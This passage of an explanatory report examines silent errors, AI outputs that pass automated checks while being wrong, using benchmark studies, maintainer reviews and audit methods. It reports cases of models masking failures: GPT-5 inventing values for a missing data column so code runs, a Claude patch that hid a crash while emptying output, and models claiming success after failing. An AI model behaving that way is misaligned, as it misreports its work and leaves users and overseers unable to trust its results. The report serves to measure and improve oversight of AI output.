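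The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved a note in a file saying that a task was complete. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the LLM to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention, and another program removed the code before sending the reply. The user received no answers for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed. The checks did not detect the failure, but a user waiting for a reply could notice it.

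The 60-day failure affected backups to an external drive. The operating system was denying scheduled programs access to the drive, and it also blocked the tools the operators used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. A reader of the agent's daily messages would have seen no sign of the failure.

For months, the count of passed checks included 67 governance checks that passed whatever happened. The program looked for their instructions in the wrong field, so it ran an empty piece of code instead. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule to see whether a new check would raise an alarm.

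Wu later audited the first 15 incidents. The existing governance checks would have fully prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they had missed a kind of problem that nobody had thought to test for. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards blocked at least half of the same class of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

Wu included only incidents that every automated indicator had missed, so the zero is less surprising than it sounds. The figures also come from a single system, which its own operators assessed, and Wu notes that the person reading the output may have been unusually attentive.

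That attention was partly deliberate, as Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no programming allowed. These sessions kept finding more silent failures than the automatic checks did. An LLM that criticised the previous day's output also found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own program. But a sampling fault led it to report a complete message as cut off, so it needed checking too.

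### When a check removes a clue

The remarks that led Wu to failures were often about form, such as "this digest looks shallow", "why two windows?" and a complaint that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. None of these identified a false statement. A program that filled out short digests or merged duplicate messages could have made the output look normal without fixing the underlying fault.

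A surface fault is better evidence of substantive errors when both have the same cause. A person in a hurry may misspell a name and also copy an amount incorrectly. An LLM can write fluent, well-formatted text whether or not it has understood the task, so its tidiness is weaker evidence of care than a person's would be. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* similarly notes that generative AI has made some traditional signs of preparation in pull requests easier to produce. Some visible faults in AI output are still useful clues. In Jeong's audit of biomedical citations, the model that invented the most references also had the highest rate of real references that did not support its claims.

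A system that retries until an output passes removes such a clue, because the recipient sees only the final version. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, 80 of 100 requests passed at the first attempt, and 12.5% of their outputs were silently wrong. Among the 20 that needed a retry, 27% were silently wrong. A reviewer with time to examine 20 outputs would find about five silent errors by choosing the retried ones, but about three by choosing at random.

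A developer can preserve this information by recording each failed attempt and each automatic repair, such as a corrected spelling or a replaced link, and showing the record to the reviewer. The recipient still gets a clean output, and the reviewer can see where the system had trouble.

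## Whether reliability gains are partly a shift to silent errors

When a company replaces a model with a newer one, more of the output usually passes the same checks, and users report fewer crashes. According to premise 5 of the argument, part of this gain is not real. The pass rate alone cannot show how large that part is, because it counts wrong outputs that pass the same as correct ones.

### Splitting a rise in the pass rate

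Suppose an older model attempts 100 tasks and 60 of its outputs pass the check. A newer model attempts the same tasks and 80 pass. Two invented cases show how differently this could come about:

| Per 100 tasks | Older model | Newer model, case A | Newer model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 74 | 62 |
| Wrong but passes | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Rejected | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |

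Suppose a partial verifier accepts 60 of 100 answers from an older model and 80 of 100 from a newer one, and 10% of the older model's accepted answers are wrong. In case A, all 20 additional passes are answers that became correct, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls to 7.5%. In case B, only eight became correct and the other 12 are wrong answers that began to pass, so the share rises to 22.5%. The error log shows rejections halving in both cases.

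In the *c*, *v*, *s* model, the pass rate is *c* + *s* as long as the check rejects no correct outputs, so a rise in the pass rate is the change in *c* plus the change in *s*. If *f* is the false acceptance rate, then

*s* = (1 − *c*) × *f*.

A more accurate model makes fewer errors for the check to miss. Silent errors therefore become more common only if *f* grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In case B, the error rate falls from 46% to 38% while *f* rises from 13% to 47%.

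These totals can hide changes in both directions. The newer model in case A might have solved 25 tasks that the older one got wrong and failed five that the older one got right. A company that depends on those five tasks would need to compare the models task by task.

Telling case A from case B requires a deep audit of both models' accepted outputs by the same standard, but standards tend to become stricter over time. If auditors ran some additional tests in 2024 and also looked for security holes in 2026, silent errors would seem to have risen even if the models were equally good. The safest method is to keep the older model's outputs and have the same people grade them together with the new ones, without knowing which model wrote which.

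### Stronger models' wrong programs pass more often

The best evidence for a shift comes from the HumanEval programming exercises, where the much larger HumanEval+ test collection serves as the deep audit. Stroebl and colleagues reported that more accurate models had a larger share of their wrong programs pass the original tests. In October 2026, Iyengar calculated this share, the false acceptance rate, for 17 models. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.97. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. On MBPP, a similar set of exercises, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

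Both calculations use the programs and test results that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so what Iyengar calls a replication confirms the earlier analysis without adding a second experiment. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from a separate collection, CodeContests, and found the same ordering. Only three models wrote those programs, so that ordering would occur by chance one time in six.

A likely reason for the pattern is that stronger models' wrong programs fail on rarer inputs. A weak model asked for the largest invoice amount might return the first one in the list, which fails almost any test. The version that starts its running maximum at 0 fails only when every amount is a refund. If a test suite had seven random inputs, a program that is wrong on 45% of inputs would pass about 1.5% of the time, and one that is wrong on 15% would pass about 32%. A moderate improvement in the typical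 wrong program could therefore produce the whole range Iyengar found.

Real tests are not random, and gaps in them also let weak models' mistakes through. In one of Stroebl and colleagues' examples, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B's function also cut off everything after the decimal point, and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. In another, Code Llama 7B's function sorted a list of number words but dropped repeated words.

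The exercises may also explain part of the pattern. A strong model solves most of them, so its few wrong programs may come mainly from exercises with weak tests or unclear descriptions. For example, one HumanEval exercise does not specify how to handle an empty list. Some programs stop with an error, while the extended tests expect an empty list back, and a user might accept either. Stroebl and colleagues also removed 28 MBPP exercises because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mostly due to faults in the extended tests. Any remaining faults of this kind would make correct programs count as false acceptances. This would inflate a strong model's rate the most, because it makes few real errors.

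Iyengar found that the pattern can disappear when a check gives a score instead of a verdict. The test used 19 reward models, models trained to score answers, on mathematics problems. With a fixed passing score, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed more often than those from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B for 16 of the 19. Iyengar then set a separate passing score for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often for only nine of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A developer can correct for this by adjusting the passing score after changing models, but a unit test that only passes or fails has no passing score to adjust.

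### More silent errors, but more reliable output

A higher false acceptance rate does not by itself mean that the accepted output is worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with Vicuna-7B's false acceptance rate solves 15% of the exercises and one with GPT-4o's rate solves 90%. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues' estimates supply both figures:

| | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Silent errors per 100 attempts | Precision of accepted output |
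|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 15% (assumed) | 1.5% | 1.3 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 25% | 11.0 | 84% |
| Strong model | 90% (assumed) | 31% | 3.1 | 97% |

The strong model makes more than twice as many silent errors as the weak model, but it writes six times as many correct programs, so its accepted programs are more likely to be correct. The pass rate rises by 77 percentage points. Correct programs account for 75 of those points and wrong programs for about two.

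The middle row shows that the change from the weak model to the strong one need not be steady. From the weak model to Llama 3.1 8B, about a fifth of the rise in the pass rate consists of wrong programs that began to pass. From Llama 3.1 8B to the strong model, the pass rate rises by 26 points and accuracy by 34. The pass rate understates this second improvement because some programs that had passed while wrong are now right.

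Silent errors are most common at intermediate accuracy, because a very weak model rarely writes a program good enough to pass and a very strong one rarely writes a wrong program. A better model's accuracy can fall back to an intermediate level if a company gives it harder work.

The figures are approximate because Iyengar calculated false acceptance exercise by exercise, and multiplying an overall rate by an overall error rate gives only a rough count. The weak model's 92% also applies only to first attempts, when most of its accepted programs solve the easiest exercises. Stroebl and colleagues' main figure gives every exercise equal weight, as unlimited retrying would. By that measure, the weakest models have the lowest precision, and precision rises steadily with accuracy.

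Stroebl and colleagues' figure doesn't contradict Iyengar's result, because the two use different denominators. The figure shows the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar's calculation gives the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises.

The harm is also hard to infer from the count, because a program that fails on 15% of inputs gives fewer wrong results than one that fails on 45%, but users may take longer to discover the fault. Vicuna-7B appeared in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, and current models solve nearly all of these short exercises, so the data show that the effect exists but not how large it is today.

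### What maintainers would merge

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used human judgement as the deep audit on larger programming tasks. It asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept patches that AI agents had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI has since abandoned. Maintainers decide which changes become part of a project, so their approval is closer to practical use than a passed test.

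METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Two were from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests rejected work that a maintainer would accept. That happened for only one of the 27 issues these patches covered, so in its main analysis METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every failed patch.

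The reviews took place on GitHub, as they normally would, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They could not run tests or linters, because the patches applied to old versions of the projects. METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader. If this made them less careful, the study missed some faults. The maintainers also had to ignore missing tests, which would normally be a reason to send a patch back.

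People often disagree about whether a patch is good enough. To measure this, METR included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its patches.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. The unadjusted averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 100 of the 265 patches that had passed, or 38%. That is about 55% of their acceptance rate for the human patches, which is why METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

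The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that a maintainer's personal taste counts against AI patches as often as against human ones. Some maintainers may also have recognised old human patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse. However, METR got similar results with a more lenient measure, which counted a patch as a success if it was rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the models' scores on it were still only about half their scores on the tests.

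METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after getting comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the objections. The study measures how misleading a pass rate can be for first drafts.

### Is the gap growing?

If newer models were getting better at passing tests without being right, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate should widen over time. METR found that it widened by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error of 5.5 makes this weak evidence, since it remains plausible that the gap is not growing at all. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only the models that had led the benchmark when they appeared, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a gap that is growing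 or shrinking quickly.

The trend also varied by project. The gap grew by 21.4 points a year for Sphinx and shrank by 12.1 for scikit-learn, though the scikit-learn estimate has a standard error of 10. One maintainer reviewed all the Sphinx patches, so that person's preferences may account for a good part of the overall trend.

Even a clearly growing gap would not show that a rising share of the passing patches was faulty. The number of passing patches rose from 30 of 95 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 of 95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If maintainers had accepted the same 55% of passing patches from every model, after the adjustment, the gap would still have grown from about 14 points to about 30 in some 15 months, because there were more passing patches to reject. That is roughly 12 points a year, slightly more than METR's estimate of 9.6. So the number of passing patches that maintainers would reject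 probably rose, but their share of all passing patches did not clearly change.

### Untidy code and code that does not work

Only some of the rejected patches contain silent errors of the kind that matters most here. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs, and some broke other code. Others were rejected only for code quality, for instance because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. These patches may work perfectly for users and cause trouble only when someone next has to change the code. This is one reason METR's figure of one half is so much higher than the 11% of passing patches that the PatchDiff study considered wrong.

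The mix of reasons changed from one Claude model to the next, and not always in the same direction:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, of 95 | Main change from the model before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Maintainers accepted many more patches, but also found more that passed the tests and did not work properly |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Far fewer patches failed the tests, but many of the additional passes had poor code quality, and acceptance hardly rose |
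| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Code quality improved |

The step to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is consistent with a shift to silent errors. Most of the gain may have been real, but some visible failures became patches that passed but were wrong.

The size of the real gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 depends on how the patches are judged. A maintainer would have merged barely more patches than before. A user who cared only whether the software worked would have seen an improvement, because patches that used to fail now had only stylistic problems.

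With Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three more patches passed the tests, but the patches got better, and the pass rate doesn't reflect most of this progress. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models but had substantially more code quality problems, so models with nearly equal pass rates can leave reviewers different amounts of work.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

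### The missing column

In a January 2026 guest article for IEEE Spectrum, Jamie Twiss, whose company builds credit-risk models, made the most direct claim of a shift to silent errors. Twiss argued that older coding assistants mostly failed with syntax errors and crashes, while newer ones more often produce code that runs but gives the wrong result. According to the summary in hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), Twiss also thinks that the leading models stopped improving during 2025 and have recently become worse, and Twiss sometimes goes back to an older version.

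Twiss tested nine versions of ChatGPT on a short program that could not be repaired. The program loaded a table of data and added 1 to each value in a column called `index_value`, but the table had no such column, so the program stopped with an error. Twiss sent each version the program and the error message ten times, asking for corrected code without commentary.

By Twiss's count, GPT-4 was helpful in all ten trials, usually by pointing out that the column was missing or adding code that would report the problem. GPT-4.1 printed the table's actual column names in nine of its ten trials, so that the user could look for the right one. GPT-5 made the program run every time by adding 1 to each row's number and storing the result as if it came from the missing column. The program then produced plausible but meaningless numbers instead of crashing.

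This test shows the failure clearly, but it contains only 90 answers to a single problem, so it reveals little about other problems. The prompt's wording may also have affected the results. Twiss asked for code only, which ruled out the most natural way to report a missing column, so a model that follows instructions closely had to say nothing about the column or disobey. Someone who writes `index_value` might well mean the row number, which programmers call the index. GPT-5's guess was therefore not absurd, but the user would still need to know that the model had guessed.

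The test also cannot show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because no correct repair existed and every answer had to be either a visible failure or a silent one. It only measures what a model does when it cannot succeed. A newer model could handle impossible requests worse and still make fewer silent errors overall if it succeeded at more of the possible ones.

Other results are mixed. In Advani's customer-service conversations, GPT-5.2 was the model least likely to claim success after failing. METR's study is also evidence against the claim that models had stopped improving, since maintainers accepted more patches from the newer models, up to September 2025.

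Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a similar case from real work. A developer at the security firm asked Claude for help with a crash in Vendetect, one of the firm's programs. Claude blamed a complicated function that analyses code repositories, and it submitted an extensive patch. The colleague who reviewed the patch at first found Claude's explanation plausible. The crash was gone, but Vendetect now produced empty output.

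The unit tests failed on this patch, which exposed the error that the repair had hidden. A schema listing the table's required columns could have helped Twiss too, by letting the program report the missing one before any model tried to work around it.

### Newer models and stricter graders

By late 2026, some evaluations had begun to grade more than whether code passes its tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark built around METR's question of whether a maintainer would merge the patch. Experienced maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each patch is run against tests the agent has not seen. It must also meet criteria covering whether it behaves correctly, breaks anything, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.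 Lu and colleagues put the benchmark's false positive rate 81% below that of SWE-Bench Pro.

A second version followed in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter requirements for correctness and design, and more varied tasks, including security patches. The tasks are also larger. The maintainers' own solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. A patch that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero, however good the rest of it is. Cognition published scores for six models on both versions:

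| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |

The gap between the best and worst models is less than eight points on version 1.1 and almost 22 on version 2.0. SWE-2 falls from third place to last. One explanation is that some models' patches always had weaknesses that the older criteria did not cover. This fits Cognition's experience with its own coding agent. The company's engineers find that models struggle to work out what the user intends, respect unwritten constraints and anticipate long-term consequences. Ordinary tests would rarely detect these failings.

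But the two versions differ in both tasks and standards, and larger tasks alone could have widened the gap between the models' scores. Some developers may also have tuned their models to tasks like those in version 1.1. Cognition could separate these effects by grading the same patches under both sets of criteria. If the weaker models' scores fell much further than the stronger models' under the newer criteria, the older criteria must have been missing more of the weaker models' errors.

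For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI's staff gave six recent models tasks from the group's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, which combines many test results, but in the hand grading Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

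A difference that large between two models with similar benchmark results shows that benchmarks can miss much of what a careful reader values. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have trouble identifying the most important findings. A schema check or link checker would not catch these faults. However, some of the 17 points may reflect different skills rather than hidden errors, because the benchmarks and the research tasks cover different kinds of work. The comparison also covers a single moment, so it cannot show whether silent errors have become more common across model generations.

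### Estimating what the checks miss

An organisation can estimate how many errors its own checks miss without waiting for published studies. The most direct method is to audit a random sample of accepted outputs in depth. The sample has to be random because outputs that users complain about overrepresent visible errors, and outputs chosen because they look suspicious overrepresent errors of any kind.

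Audits of a practical size give only rough estimates when errors are rare. If experts find three errors in 100 accepted outputs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. In the HumanEval illustration, silent errors rose from 1.3 per 100 attempts with one model to 3.1 with the other. A company would have to audit the accepted outputs from about 1,000 attempts by each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This may be partly why there is so little direct evidence on whether silent errors are increasing.

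Auditors' mistakes also matter more when errors are rare. If 3% of outputs are wrong and the auditors find all of these, but also fault 2% of the correct ones, then about two of every five errors they report are false alarms. Such mistakes can be common. When maintainers reviewed METR's set of human patches, which their own projects had once accepted, they turned down almost a third. Including some outputs already known to be good, as METR did, makes it possible to measure how often auditors reject correct work.

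An audit can also sample more heavily where errors are likely, as long as the final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Errors are likely in outputs that needed several attempts, and poor style can be another sign of them. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow simple rules about naming, line length and comments. For every model they tested, programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones broke these rules more often than correct programs did.

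An audit also has to represent the model now in use. Iyengar used a small sample of agent systems to try to predict how many SWE-bench issues a large pool of them could solve. When the sample contained only the oldest systems, every prediction method badly underestimated the rest of the pool. For the same reason, Iyengar recommends remeasuring the false acceptance rate after each model change.

Planting faults is a cheaper way to test the reviewers. Someone inserts known errors into outputs before review and counts how many the reviewers find. If they find 15 of 20, they probably miss about a quarter of real errors that are equally hard to spot. Realistic faults are hard to plant, though. In Verma's study of legal citations, LLM validators caught nearly all the cases swapped in from unrelated documents but missed many of the wrong page numbers. A company that planted only the first kind would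 greatly overestimate how well its review works. Any company that plants faults also has to remove every one afterwards.

The overlap between two independent reviewers gives an estimate without any planted faults. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two bookkeepers separately check the same batch of accepted invoice records:

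1. The first bookkeeper finds 24 errors and the second finds 20. Twelve of the errors are on both lists.
2. The second bookkeeper found 12 of the first one's 24 errors, which suggests that the second finds about half of all errors.
3. If the second bookkeeper's 20 errors are half of the total, the batch contains about 40.
4. The two lists together contain 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so about eight remain undetected.

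The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 24 × 20 / 12. The test generators DiffTGen and Randoop exposed faults in 27 and 31 of 189 Java patches, with only seven in common. The formula gives about 120 faulty patches, more than twice the 51 they found between them. Because the overlap is so small, the true number could be from about 60 to 165 even if the method's assumptions hold.

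The main assumption is that an error found by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If two tools specialise in different faults, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high, which may have happened with the test generators. The estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same errors, because their findings then overlap too much. As an extreme case, suppose a batch contains 100 errors, 40 of them invisible to both bookkeepers, and each bookkeeper finds half of the other 60. Each finds 30 errors, with about 15 in common, so the formula gives 60 and leaves out the 40 invisible errors.

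LLM judges come close to this case. In Iyengar's data, a judge accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics problem about half the time. If eight judges had made their mistakes independently, at least six would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time, but this happened with a third of the wrong answers. Two such judges may agree closely and still miss many of the same errors, so at least one reviewer should work differently, for instance by recalculating the total from the original invoices instead of reading the agent's records.
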